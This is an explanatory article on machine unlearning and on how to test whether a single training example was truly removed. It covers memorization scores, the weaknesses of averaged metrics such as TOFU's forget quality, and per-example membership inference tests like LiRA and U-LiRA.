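# Uneven forgetting in machine unlearning, and how to verify the removal of a single training example

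## What does it mean for a model to forget one example?

Machine unlearning is the attempt to change a trained model so that it behaves as if certain examples had never been in its training data. Cao and Yang coined the term in 2015. According to *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026), most of the early work had a legal motive. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives individuals a right to have their data erased, and someone may exercise that right after a company has trained a model on the data. Such a request can concern a single photograph or message, and a method that works well on most other people's data doesn't help the person who made the request if it fails on theirs. People may also want to remove examples that are mislabelled, outdated or maliciously planted.

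Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi pointed out in *Descent-to-Delete* (2020) that deleting a record from a database keeps it out of future models but does not remove its influence from an existing one. They also noted that outsiders can sometimes extract information about individual training points from a model trained in the standard way.

### Training with and without the example

An image classifier is trained on examples, each a photo with a label such as "cat". The model is a function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and it outputs a probability for each possible label of a photo. The model's confidence in an example is the probability it gives to that example's label. A loss function turns confidence into a penalty, called the loss. The usual loss function, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the confidence, so a confidence of 0.99 gives a loss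 of about 0.01 and a confidence of 0.05 gives a loss of about 3. Training lowers the average loss by gradient descent. For each small batch of examples in turn, the training program works out which small change in the parameters would reduce the loss, then makes that change. A language model trains in much the same way, with the next piece of text in place of the label.

Suppose some examples must be removed from the training data, $D$. These examples form the forget set, $F$, and the rest of $D$ forms the retain set, $R$. The original model is trained on all of $D$, and the retrained model is trained from scratch on $R$ alone. The retrained model is the standard for unlearning because the forget set cannot have influenced it. But retraining a large model for every deletion request would be too expensive. *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues,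 2024) cites an estimate of more than $100 million for training the language model GPT-4.

Retraining without an example can also produce many different models. Training starts from random parameters and runs through the data in a random order, so two runs on identical data end with different parameters and somewhat different confidences. If we trained a hundred models without a certain photo, their confidences on that photo might all be close to 0.97, or they might range from 0.1 to 0.8. The outputs of retrained models on an example therefore form a distribution, and each example has its own.

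### Exact and approximate unlearning

Write $A(D)$ for the model that a random training procedure $A$ produces from data $D$, and $U$ for an unlearning procedure that starts from the original model. Unlearning a set of examples $F$ is exact if $U(A(D),F)$ has the same distribution as $A(D \setminus F)$. Retraining on $D \setminus F$ achieves this trivially. SISA, a scheme by Bourtoule and colleagues (2021), reduces the computation by splitting the data into shards and training a separate model on each. *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (2026) explains that a deletion then requires retraining only the affected parts, but the whole structure must be stored and maintained. Hayes and colleagues note that if the deletion requests fall across most of the shards, the computation can approach that of retraining one model on all the data.

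Approximate unlearning settles for a distribution close to that of retraining. The standard way to say how close comes from differential privacy, a framework that limits how much any single record can shift the output of a computation. In the form most papers now use, which goes back to Neel and colleagues, $U$ is an $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-unlearning procedure if for every set $B$ of possible models

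$$\Pr[U(A(D),F)\in B] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D\setminus F)\in B]+\delta$$

$$\Pr[A(D\setminus F)\in B] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[U(A(D),F)\in B]+\delta$$

In other words, unlearned models have any given property about as often as retrained models do, up to a factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ and a small allowance $\delta$. For example, if 20% of retrained models have confidence above 0.9 in this photo, then with $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.01$, the share of unlearned models that do must be between about 17% and 23%. When $\varepsilon=\delta=0$, the two shares are equal for every property, and unlearning is exact.

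Parameters close to those of a model retrained without an example can still reveal that the example was in the training data. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019), which defined the guarantee for removing a single example, illustrates this with a linear model whose weights all start at zero and a feature that occurs in exactly one training example. The weight on that feature becomes non-zero only if the example was in the data. A removal procedure that shrinks the weight to nearly zero brings the model very close to the retrained one, but anyone who sees that the weight isn't zero knows the example was there.

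Linear and other simple models have fast procedures with proofs of $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-unlearning, but large neural networks are harder. According to *Attribute-to-Delete* (2024), by Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues, researchers mostly test by experiment whether a method meets the definition. They test it on model outputs, since a direct check would mean comparing distributions over millions or billions of parameters. Work on proofs continues. *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (2025) uses a variant of the definition that compares the unlearned model with the output of a "certifying algorithm".

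*Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* (Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2023) summarizes two objections to the retraining standard. Thudi and colleagues proved that training on two datasets with no example in common can lead to almost identical parameters, so reaching the parameters that retraining would produce doesn't prove that a model has forgotten anything. Goel and colleagues argued that a model may have forgotten an example without matching a particular retrained model, because retraining with other settings would have produced a different model. Both objections are stronger against judging one finished model by its parameters than against comparing distributions of outputs under a fixed training procedure. They also make clear that $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-unlearning is a property of a procedure over many possible runs, not of the one model a company has deployed.

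Radić, Singhal and Sanyal prove in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (2026) that different datasets can produce the same trained model but require very different models after the same examples are removed. The correct model after forgetting therefore depends on the remaining training data, as well as on the original model and the example to be forgotten.

"Unlearning" is also used for different goals, such as making a language model refuse questions about weapons. Yoon, Jun and No, in *Position* (2026), want to reserve the word for removing a precisely specified forget set, with retraining as the baseline. Triantafillou and colleagues would call that "untraining" and keep "unlearning" for the removal of a whole concept or behaviour. Whichever term is used, removing one example belongs to the narrower problem of removing a specified forget set.

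### Two photographs

Under the retraining standard, forgetting an example does not have to mean getting it wrong. A model that never saw a particular photo of a cat will usually still call it a cat, because it saw thousands of others. The part that has to go is whatever the model owes to that photo alone. Feldman, in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019), gave this a number, the memorization score. For example $i$, with input $x_i$ and label $y_i$,

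$$\mathrm{mem}(A,D,i)=\Pr_{h\sim A(D)}[h(x_i)=y_i]-\Pr_{h\sim A(D\setminus i)}[h(x_i)=y_i]$$

Some models are trained with the example and others without it. Feldman considers the example's label memorized when the share of models that get the example right is higher in the first group than in the second by more than some fixed value, such as 0.5.

Two invented cases illustrate the score. The first is a typical, well-lit photo of a cat. Models trained on the photo classify it correctly 100% of the time and models trained without it 98% of the time, so the score is 0.02. The second is a photo of a cat mislabelled as a chair. Models trained on this photo predict "chair" 99% of the time, because they can fit nearly anything in their training data. Models trained without it predict "chair" 5% of the time, so the score is 0.94.

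Correct forgetting changes almost nothing for the first photo, because the original model already behaves like a retrained one on that photo. *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues, 2024) describes unlearning such examples as "unnecessary or trivial". For the second photo, correct forgetting means a drop of 94 percentage points.

Measuring the score directly takes a great deal of computing, because it means retraining the model many times without each example. Feldman and Zhang, in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020), put this at millions of training runs for a dataset of 50,000 examples. They instead trained each model on a random 70% of the data, so that every run counted as a "with" run for the examples it included and a "without" run for the rest. From 2,000 such models on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos, they estimated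 that about 32% of the examples had scores of 0.3 or more. The high-scoring examples they looked at were a mixture of atypical and mislabelled photos.

*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) concludes that the score measures generalization rather than memorization. Networks fit nearly all of their training data, so the first term is usually close to 1, and most of the variation comes from the second term, which depends on whether the rest of the data suffices to predict the label. The paper's own measure, the accuracy with which a network reproduces random labels attached to its training images, showed no correlation with Feldman's scores on the image dataset CIFAR-100. This may be a serious objection for the study of memorization, but it matters little for unlearning, because a removal has to close the gap between "with" and "without" whether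 or not that gap is called memorization.

A more important limitation here is that the score counts only right and wrong answers. If models have a confidence of 0.999 on a photo after training with it and 0.8 after training without it, the photo can score 0, even though anyone who reads the probabilities can see the difference.

### A target for each example

So each example has its own target, which is the distribution of confidence, or of loss, that retrained models show on it. An example is under-forgotten if the unlearned model is more confident in its assigned label than a retrained model would be, and over-forgotten if it is less confident. Suppose an unlearning method is run many times, and each of the two photos from the last section gets its assigned label in 60% of the runs. The typical cat is then over-forgotten, at 38 points below its target, and the mislabelled one is under-forgotten,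 at 55 points above.

Over-forgetting is also a privacy failure, because conspicuously poor performance on an ordinary photo can reveal that somebody asked for its removal, as Kurmanji and colleagues stress. They also point out that the purpose of unlearning matters. An operator who wants to remove a harmful bias may want the error on the forget set to be as high as possible, while a person exercising a right to erasure has reason to consider such a high error a fault.

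How a model should respond to a forgotten example depends on which examples remain in the training data. Triantafillou and colleagues illustrate this with a toy dataset of shapes from which two circles and a star are to be removed. A model retrained without them still gets the two circles right because many other circles remain, but it gets the star wrong because few other stars do.

### Five methods

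Most practical unlearning methods for neural networks start from the original model and train it a little further. Five of them appear repeatedly in the experiments on single examples.

Gradient ascent reverses training on the forget set by changing the parameters in the direction that increases the loss on those examples. In *Model Sparsity Can Simplify Machine Unlearning* (2023), Jia, Liu and colleagues found that it took about 2% of the computation needed to retrain a small image classifier. But cross-entropy has no upper limit, so nothing in the method itself stops the ascent, and Zhao and colleagues report that it tends to damage the model's general performance.

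NegGrad+, also called GA+, combines gradient ascent on the forget set with gradient descent on the retain set. *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* (Tang and Khanna, 2025) defines the quantity to minimize as $\alpha$ times the average loss on the retain set minus $(1-\alpha)$ times the average loss on the forget set. A larger $\alpha$ protects the retained examples better but puts less weight on forgetting. The two terms can interfere with each other, most obviously when a forgotten example resembles a retained one.

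SCRUB, by Kurmanji and colleagues, uses two copies of the original model, a frozen "teacher" and a "student" that is trained. Training alternates between moving the student's predictions towards the teacher's on the retain set and moving them away on the forget set, then ends with some extra rounds on the retain set to repair damage. This can push the error on the forget set too high for privacy purposes, so a variant saves a copy of the student after every round and goes back to the one whose error on the forget set is closest to the final student's error on similar photos that were never in training.

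The l1-sparse method continues training the model on only the retain set, with a penalty on the sum of the absolute values of the parameters, which drives many of them to zero. The hope is that the network loses what it learned from the forget set as it trains on other data with fewer active parameters. In 2023, Jia and colleagues supported this idea with a bound, derived for gradient ascent, on the distance between the unlearned and retrained models. The bound shrinks as more parameters are zero.

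Negative preference optimization, or NPO, is for language models. It adapts a technique that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, and *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) introduced it as a version with the worse answers only. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ from the forget set, let $r$ be the probability the current model gives to $y$ divided by the probability the original model gave it. The loss, as *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) writes it out, is the average of

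$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1+r^{\beta}\right)$$

Differentiating this gives the gradient-ascent step multiplied by $2r^{\beta}/(1+r^{\beta})$. This factor is 1 at the start, when $r=1$, and falls towards 0 as the response becomes unlikely. With $\beta=0.9$, the setting in *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), the factor is about 0.03 once a response has fallen to a hundredth of its original probability. As $\beta$ goes to 0, the factor approaches 1 and NPO becomes plain gradient ascent.

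The brake depends on how far the model has moved from its starting point, not on how far it still is from a retrained model. None of the five objectives contains the target for an individual example, which Georgiev and colleagues call the "missing targets" problem. This is also why Yoon and colleagues classify gradient ascent and NPO as output suppression. Both methods make a response less likely, but neither guarantees a model like the retrained one.

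### Guessing who was in the training data

Researchers usually use membership inference attacks to test whether an unlearning method has met its targets. In the original form of the attack, a tester looks at a model's outputs on an example and guesses whether the example was in the training data. Models tend to be more confident about examples they have trained on, so even a crude rule such as "confidence above 0.95 means member" can beat chance. To test unlearning, the tester is given, with equal probability, either an example the model trained on and then unlearned or one it never trained on, and must say which it is. If unlearning reproduces the distribution of retrained models, no rule does better than 50%. Otherwise, unusually low confidence can reveal an unlearned example just as unusually high confidence can. The strongest rules compare how likely the observed output is if the example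 was unlearned with how likely it is if the model never trained on it. Because rules vary widely in strength, a score near 50% means little without knowing which attack produced it, and Hayes and colleagues argue that weak attacks had given the field a false sense of privacy.

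## What do average scores hide?

Papers on unlearning usually report one number for the whole forget set, although each forgotten example has its own target. Suppose the forget set holds 100 examples, and retrained models have a loss of 3.0 on every one of them, which corresponds to a confidence of about 5%. After unlearning, 90 examples have a loss of 3.2 and the other ten have a loss of 1.2. The mean is (90 × 3.2 + 10 × 1.2) / 100 = 3.0, which matches the retrained models. But the unlearned model still has a confidence of about 30% on each of the ten examples, six times that of the retrained models.

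The mean hides the ten large misses because the other 90 examples miss slightly in the opposite direction. Averaging the absolute misses prevents them from cancelling and gives 0.36. But the average would also be 0.36 if the model missed by only that much on all 100 examples. The 95th percentile of the absolute misses would distinguish the two cases, since it would be 1.8 in the first and 0.36 in the second.

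### Accuracy on the forget set

The usual score for image classifiers compares the unlearned model's accuracy on the forget set with a retrained model's. Retrained models have 98% accuracy on the typical cat and 5% on the cat labeled "chair", an average of 51.5%, so an unlearning method that left both photos at 51.5% would get a perfect score. Like the memorization score, accuracy also ignores how confident the model is.

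Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, show how much this can matter. They trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes, and built a forget set from two kinds of photo: "vulnerable" ones, which a membership inference attack detects easily in a trained model, and "protected" ones, which it doesn't. They tuned four unlearning methods to match the accuracy of retraining as closely as possible. Then they ran a per-example attack, which has a separate decision rule for each photo, on the vulnerable photos. They learned those rules from 90 shadow models that they had trained on known data. In their paper, GA+ first raises the loss on the forget set and then trains on the retain set, and NegGrad+ is tested separately.

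| Method | Accuracy gap to retraining, whole forget set | Attack AUC, vulnerable photos | Detected at 1% false positives, vulnerable photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| l1-sparse | 4 points | 56.85% | 1.9% |
| SCRUB | 7.5 points | 73.53% | 8.53% |
| GA+ | 7.75 points | 76.17% | 22.75% |
| NegGrad+ | 15.5 points | 77.54% | 18.48% |

AUC is the chance that the attack gives a random unlearned photo a higher score than a random photo the model never trained on, so 50% is no better than guessing. The last column is the share of unlearned photos the attack detects when its threshold wrongly flags 1% of the photos the model never trained on.

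SCRUB and GA+ are a quarter of a point apart on accuracy, but the attack detects well over twice as many photos after GA+. These figures come from a single run of training and unlearning, and the real difference may be smaller: over ten runs, Naderloui and colleagues measured an average of 11.8% for SCRUB. (Repeating only the unlearning step would not have settled this, because results can depend heavily on the trained model it starts from, as Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the Importance of Multiple Training Seeds for Evaluating Machine Unlearning*, found.)

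### Pooled attacks

A membership inference attack tests individual examples, but it can still average over them, both in how it makes its guesses and in how the tester counts those guesses.

A population attack applies one rule to all examples. In the version that Naderloui and colleagues tested, the rule came from the pooled outputs of all the shadow models on all the target photos. A rule like this works poorly on the ten examples at the start of this section. A loss of 1.2 is suspicious on a photo whose target is 3.0, but many photos that a model has never seen have a loss of 1.2 or less because they are easy. On the same vulnerable photos, the per-example attack's detection rate at 1% false positives was on average about 12 times higher than the population attack's on CIFAR-10, and about 9 times higher on CIFAR-100.

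Language-model benchmarks also use pooled attacks. *OpenUnlearning* (2025), a toolkit of many unlearning methods and scores, includes an attack that uses the model's confidence to try to distinguish the forget set from a holdout set of unseen text. A related score, PrivLeak, compares the AUC of such an attack on the unlearned model with its AUC on a retrained model. *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025) treats a PrivLeak close to zero as "no privacy risk", and a strongly positive or negative value as a sign of too little or too much unlearning. But suppose half of the forget set has a lower loss than everything in the holdout set, and the other half has a higher loss than everything in it. A random forgotten example then has a lower loss than a random holdout example exactly half of the time, so the AUC is 50%, as it would be after a perfect removal, even though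 no example was removed correctly.

Better guesses don't help if the tester then counts them over the whole dataset. The clearest evidence comes from Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*. Their subject was ordinary training, and whether certain ways of training protect the people in the data. They used 20,000 classifiers, each trained on a random half of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training photos, so that about 10,000 models had seen any given photo and about 10,000 had not. Their attack already adjusted its score to each photo. They measured its success in two ways:

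- **Over the dataset.** They set one threshold that wrongly flagged 0.1% of the photos a model had not trained on. The attack then detected 4% of the photos it had trained on.
- **For each photo.** They set a threshold for that photo alone, which wrongly flagged at most 0.1% of the models trained without it. They then counted how many of the models trained with it the attack flagged. For the most vulnerable photo, this was 99.9%.

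So an attacker could be almost certain about that one photo, although the usual figure was 4%. The top-ranked photos were mislabelled, ambiguous or odd, such as people labelled "truck", a bird on a car and a boat on land. Few photos were this exposed, and even for the 500 most vulnerable the average was only 63%.

Aerni and colleagues argue that a pooled score can improve without anyone becoming safer. They imagine a "name and shame" system that publishes only whether one particular person's photo was in the training data. That person has no privacy at all. An attacker can only guess about the other photos, so the pooled detection rate exceeds the false-positive rate by roughly one divided by the number of training photos. Doubling the dataset with harmless photos halves this excess and makes the system look more private, but the person is as exposed as before. The pooled rate measures how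 many training photos an attacker could find, while someone who has asked for their own photo to be removed needs to know whether an attacker could still detect that photo.

The same dilution affects unlearning tests with random forget sets, because most random photos are easy to protect. When Naderloui and colleagues drew the forget set at random, their attack detected 7% of the forgotten photos after unlearning with GA+, compared with 22.75% of the vulnerable photos in the mixed set. With SCRUB, the rates were 3% and 8.53%.

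Training 20,000 models for every evaluation is impractical, so Aerni and colleagues suggest testing on canaries, examples planted because they are likely to be among the most exposed. With 500 randomly mislabelled photos and only 64 models, they came close to the result for the single most vulnerable photo. They then retested five privacy defenses on canaries suited to each. Detection rates were between 2 and more than 50 times higher than on random photos, and the ranking of the defenses changed. One defense, which trains its final model only on synthetic images, looked like the most private of the five on the pooled score but had the second-worst result on canaries, where the attack detected 72.2% of the mislabelled photos at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

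### TOFU's forget quality

One of the best-known scores for language models is "forget quality", from the *TOFU* benchmark by Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024). They had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 question-answer pairs about each, then trained language models on those pairs. The task is to remove 2, 10 or 20 of the authors (40, 200 or 400 pairs). Since the authors don't exist, a model can know about them only from this training.

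The score starts from a "truth ratio" for each question $q$. Let $\tilde a$ be a paraphrase of the right answer, and let $\hat a_1,\dots,\hat a_5$ be five wrong answers in the same style, such as "Romance" in place of "Historical Fiction" for an author's genre. With $|a|$ for the length of an answer in tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model works with,

$$R(q)=\frac{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5}P(\hat a_j\mid q)^{1/|\hat a_j|}}{P(\tilde a\mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}$$

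A low ratio means that the model still favours the right answer. The tester computes the ratio for every question in the forget set, once with the unlearned model and once with a retrained one. For every value $x$, a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares the share of each model's ratios that lies at or below $x$. Its statistic $D$ is the largest difference between the two shares. Forget quality is the p-value of this test, the probability of a difference at least this large if both models' ratios came from the same distribution. For $n$ questions, *Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026) approximates it as $2e^{-nD^2}$, which depends only on $D$ and $n$.

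The piles don't record which ratio belongs to which question. Suppose the retrained model has a ratio of 0.5 on question A, whose answer is easy to guess, and 1.0 on question B, whose answer isn't. An unlearned model with 1.0 on A and 0.5 on B has over-forgotten A and still knows B. Both piles contain one 0.5 and one 1.0, so $D$ is 0 and forget quality is a perfect 1. In general, too little forgetting on some questions can offset too much on others, leaving the score unchanged. Maini and colleagues considered a paired t-test, which would compare the two models question by question, but rejected it because it tests only means. It would fail here too, since the differences of +0.5 and −0.5 average to zero. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) states that the truth ratio can detect both too little and too much unlearning "at the distribution level", which is correct, but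 a removal request concerns one item in the distribution.

A second problem is that Maini and colleagues take a high p-value as a sign of "strong forgetting", when it only means that the test failed to find a difference. With few questions, the test can miss large differences. Suppose an unlearned model matches the retrained one on 28 of 40 questions but retains the answers to the other 12, and those 12 ratios are lower than all the rest. Then $D=0.3$ and the p-value is about 0.055, so the model passes at the usual threshold of 0.05 despite leaking 30% of the answers. With 400 questions and the same share of leaks, the p-value would be about $5\times10^{-16}$. With a single question, the test could never find a significant difference.

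The test does catch gross failures. In 2024, none of the four methods that Maini and colleagues tried reached a p-value of 0.05 on the 40-question set. The test also passes models that should pass. When they compared models that had all been trained without the same authors, the p-values on questions about those authors ranged from 0.77 to 0.99. They acknowledge that a model that outputs gibberish can pass too, because it assigns similarly low probabilities to right and wrong answers, and they rely on a separate score for general usefulness to catch such models. They made that score a harmonic mean of nine numbers so that one very low number would not get averaged out, but forget quality has no similar safeguard for a single leaking question.

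A low p-value is also hard to interpret, because it doesn't show in which direction the model missed. *Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning* (Ju, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports forget quality next to "extraction strength", the average share of the original answer that the model can still complete exactly. On the 200-question set, the model before any unlearning had an extraction strength of 0.96 and a forget quality of about $10^{-12}$. After TRU, a method that trains the model to give structured refusals, extraction strength was 0 but forget quality had fallen to about $10^{-116}$. Forget quality alone would therefore rank the model higher before unlearning than after TRU. NPO had the best forget quality, 0.088, although its extraction strength of 0.036 was higher than TRU's.

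An improvement in forget quality can mislead. Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, used gradient ascent to remove 1% of the TOFU data from a model with 8 billion parameters. The base-10 logarithm of the p-value rose from −20.73 to −5.03, which looks like a large improvement, though the test still rejects the model. Yet when they asked about the parents of one of the forgotten authors, the model repeated the original answer word for word, saying that the father was a florist and the mother a game developer. The truth ratio did not reflect this because it uses a paraphrase of the answer. On the paraphrases, the unlearned and retrained models had similar losses for each question, but on the original answers the unlearned model's loss was close to zero.

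### One item, many prompts

This last case shows that even a single item's score can be misleading. A fact in a language model has no single output to check, because both the question and the answer can be worded in many ways.

ROUGE-L, a common way to score answers, measures how many words of the original answer appear in the model's answer in the same order. Testers usually report its mean over the forget set and treat lower values as better. Zero is the wrong target, however, because answers share names and stock phrases with their questions. Maini and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B scored 0.36 on the TOFU questions before it was trained on them. An unlearned model could reach the same mean while reciting ten of 100 answers in full, if the other 90 scored 0.29 each.

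ROUGE can also be misleading about an individual answer. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, asked a model after NPO what language an author it was supposed to forget writes in. The original answer was that she "typically writes her books in English to reach a global audience", and the model now answered that she mainly writes in English. ROUGE-L fell from 1.00 to 0.20 and the probability of the original answer fell from 0.98 to 0.06, although the model still gave the correct language. Another model, after gradient ascent, only repeated the word "always" and scored zero on both measures, which counts as perfect forgetting.

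Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, replaced ROUGE with a second language model that judges whether an answer is correct. On 360 queries, this judge agreed with people far better than ROUGE did, and on an existing benchmark, RWKU, the switch changed the ranking of unlearning methods. They also changed the criterion for forgetting, so that a fact counts as forgotten only if the model gets every version of its question wrong. Their own test set has 100 questions to forget, about little-known details of events such as the Salem witch trials and the eruption of Krakatoa. They wrote 15 paraphrases of each question and asked each one both alone and after three unrelated questions with their answers, which encourages the model to answer rather than refuse.

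This raised the unlearned models' accuracy on the forget set by up to 43% compared with asking each question once. On RWKU, with nine paraphrases, the increase was 6% to 28%, depending on the method. Averaging over the prompts would have obscured this remaining knowledge, because a model that reveals a fact in response to one prompt in 30 scores only about 3%, but anyone who tries all 30 gets the fact.

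Some of the increase is unrelated to failed unlearning. The original model's score also rose by 31%, because more attempts help any model, even one that had never seen the fact. A model with a 2% chance of guessing the answer on each of 30 independent attempts would guess it at least once 45% of the time. Real attempts are far from independent, and Singh and colleagues chose dates, names and places to make lucky guesses rare. Still, a worst-case score needs a target, just as an average does, and the natural target is a retrained model's worst-case score on the same prompts. They had no such model because the facts came from the language model's original training.

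### When an average is enough

The main argument for averages is that they take less compute. Measuring forget-set accuracy and forget quality requires one unlearned model and one retrained model. Maini and colleagues considered testing each question separately, as a 2023 unlearning competition had done for images, but judged this infeasible for language models because it involved more than 500 copies of the model. Aerni and colleagues estimated that measuring detection of a single photo at a 0.1% false-positive rate takes thousands of training runs.

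Averages also often rank methods correctly. In the table above, the accuracy gap and the AUC of the per-example attack put the four methods in the same order, and the detection rate at 1% false positives differs only in swapping GA+ and NegGrad+. The order also held when Naderloui and colleagues used a forget set of only vulnerable photos, except that SCRUB and l1-sparse tied in accuracy. It did not hold when all the forgotten photos came from one class. SCRUB then had an accuracy gap of 0.3 points, compared with 7.5 for l1-sparse, but the attack did better against SCRUB, with an AUC of 61% compared with 54% for l1-sparse.

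An average score is more useful for rejecting an unlearning method than for approving one. On the forget set of vulnerable photos, NegGrad+'s accuracy differed from the retrained model's by 43.5 points, which is enough to show that something went wrong. The more compute-intensive test, which uses 90 shadow models, becomes worth running when the gap is as small as 0.3 points.

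## How can the removal of one example be tested?

To test the removal of a photo, a tester has to judge from a model's output on the photo whether the model unlearned it or never trained on it. Shadow models, for which the tester knows which of the two happened, show what outputs to expect in each case.

The usual way to compare the two explanations is the likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA). Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) developed it in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* for membership inference without unlearning.

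### One threshold for all photos

The simplest attack flags a photo as a member of the training set if the model's loss on it is below a fixed threshold. Carlini and colleagues tried this in 2021 on a CIFAR-10 classifier with 92% test accuracy, and the attack was correct 60% of the time. However, it could not identify any members with confidence. Of the 1% of photos with the lowest loss, only 48% were members. It was much better at identifying non-members, since all of the 1% with the highest loss had not been in the training set.

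Like other population attacks, this one fails because loss varies so much between photos. Carlini and colleagues trained 1,024 models on random subsets of CIFAR-10 and found that some photos had a low loss even in models that weren't trained on them, while others had a fairly high loss even in models that were.

They also argued that an attack's overall accuracy is the wrong measure. Suppose attack A identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else, while attack B has a 50.05% chance of being right about anyone. Both are 50.05% accurate, but only A threatens anybody. The true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate distinguishes them.

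### The likelihood ratio

LiRA gives every photo its own test. According to the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a basic result in statistics, the best test at any given false-positive rate compares how likely the observation is under each explanation. For a model $f$ and a photo $x$ with label $y$, this likelihood ratio is

$$\Lambda(f;x,y)=\frac{p(f\mid Q_{\text{in}}(x,y))}{p(f\mid Q_{\text{out}}(x,y))}$$

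where $Q_{\text{in}}$ is the distribution of models trained with the photo and $Q_{\text{out}}$ the distribution of models trained without it. Nobody can compute these densities for a large neural network, so LiRA replaces the whole model with one number, its confidence in the photo's label.

Confidences are awkward to work with because they lie between 0 and 1 and crowd together near the ends. LiRA therefore rescales them with the logit function,

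$$\phi(p)=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

which turns 0.5 into 0, 0.9 into about 2.2 and 0.999 into about 6.9. Carlini and colleagues found that a photo's logits across many models roughly follow a Gaussian, or bell curve, while its confidences and losses do not. The tester can fit a Gaussian with fairly few shadow models because it has only two parameters, the mean and the variance. The curve also gives estimates for outputs too rare to appear among the shadow models. If a tester instead just counted how many of 100 never-trained models reached a given confidence, the lowest false-positive rate they could aim for would be 1%.

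One set of shadow models can serve for every photo if each model trains on a random half of the data.

The 2021 experiments show how much each part of the attack contributes. At a false-positive rate of 0.1% on CIFAR-10, the single loss threshold detected 0.0% of members. Setting a separate threshold for each photo raised this to 1.7%, and using the logit raised it to 1.9%. Fitting Gaussians raised it to 5.6%, and also querying the model on flipped and shifted copies of each photo raised it to 8.4%. These figures come from attacks with 256 shadow models. With fewer than 64, performance dropped quickly, and estimating one variance for all photos, but a separate mean for each, worked better.

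The detection rate also depends heavily on how the attacked model was trained. When Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues (2026) repeated the attack on CIFAR-10 in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, LiRA detected 10.3% of members at the same false-positive rate. Stronger measures against overfitting, such as more varied distortions of the training photos, reduced this to 2.7%. Starting from a network already trained on other photos reduced it further, to 0.5%.

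### U-LiRA

Hayes and colleagues adapted LiRA to unlearning in 2024. The main change is that the shadow models trained on the photo also go through the unlearning method. Their attack, U-LiRA, has four steps:

1. Sample a dataset that contains the photo, train a model on it, and apply the unlearning method to the photo. Record the logit of the unlearned model's confidence.
2. Train another model from scratch on the same data without the photo, and record its logit.
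3. Repeat this with many datasets. Fit a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ to the logits from the unlearned models, and one with mean $\hat\mu$ and variance $\hat\sigma^2$ to those from the models that never saw the photo.
4. Record the logit $o$ of the model under test and compute

$$p_{\text{member}}=\frac{h_{\text{unlearned}}}{h_{\text{unlearned}}+h_{\text{unseen}}}$$

Here $h_{\text{unlearned}}$ and $h_{\text{unseen}}$ are the heights at $o$ of the Gaussians for the unlearned models and for the models that never saw the photo. If $p_{\text{member}}$ is above 1/2, the tester concludes that the photo was in the training data. After perfect unlearning, the two Gaussians would be identical, so $p_{\text{member}}$ would be 1/2 for any output.

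Suppose the unlearned models follow $N(2,1)$ (a Gaussian with a mean of 2 and a variance of 1), the models that never saw the photo follow $N(0,1)$, and the model under test has a logit of 1.5, which is a confidence of about 82%. Both Gaussians have the same constant factor, which cancels, so

$$p_{\text{member}}=\frac{e^{-(1.5-2)^2/2}}{e^{-(1.5-2)^2/2}+e^{-(1.5-0)^2/2}}\approx\frac{0.882}{0.882+0.325}\approx 0.73$$

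A logit of 1.5 is about 2.7 times as likely if the model unlearned the photo as if it never saw it. If both cases were equally likely beforehand, the chance that the photo was in the training data is now 73%. This is weak evidence about a single model, since 6.7% of models that never saw the photo would have a logit of 1.5 or more. A tester who accepts only 1% false positives would need a logit above 2.33, which about 37% of the unlearned models have.

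The same calculation detects over-forgetting. If the unlearned models' logits followed $N(-2,1)$, a logit of −1.5 would also give 0.73. The calculation can also detect a method that produces the right average logit but too much variation. If the unlearned models' logits had the correct mean of 0 but a standard deviation of 3 instead of 1, a logit of 4 would be about 400 times as likely after unlearning as in a model trained without the photo.

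### U-LiRA against a population attack

For their main experiment, Hayes and colleagues trained 256 ResNet-18 models, a common type of image classifier, on random halves of the CIFAR-10 training photos. For each model they drew 40 forget sets of 200 photos, all from one class, and ran the unlearning method separately on each set. This produced 10,240 unlearned models per method. Half served as shadow models and half as targets for the attack. For each of the 5,000 photos in the class, they had 128 shadow models that had unlearned the photo and 128 that had never trained on it.

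Researchers compared U-LiRA with the strongest population attack they could find in the unlearning literature. The population attack takes half of the forgotten photos and an equal number of unseen ones, learns a single rule for distinguishing the model's outputs on the two groups, and applies that rule to the other half. This attack had an advantage because it learned its rule from the model it was attacking, while U-LiRA had to learn from other models.

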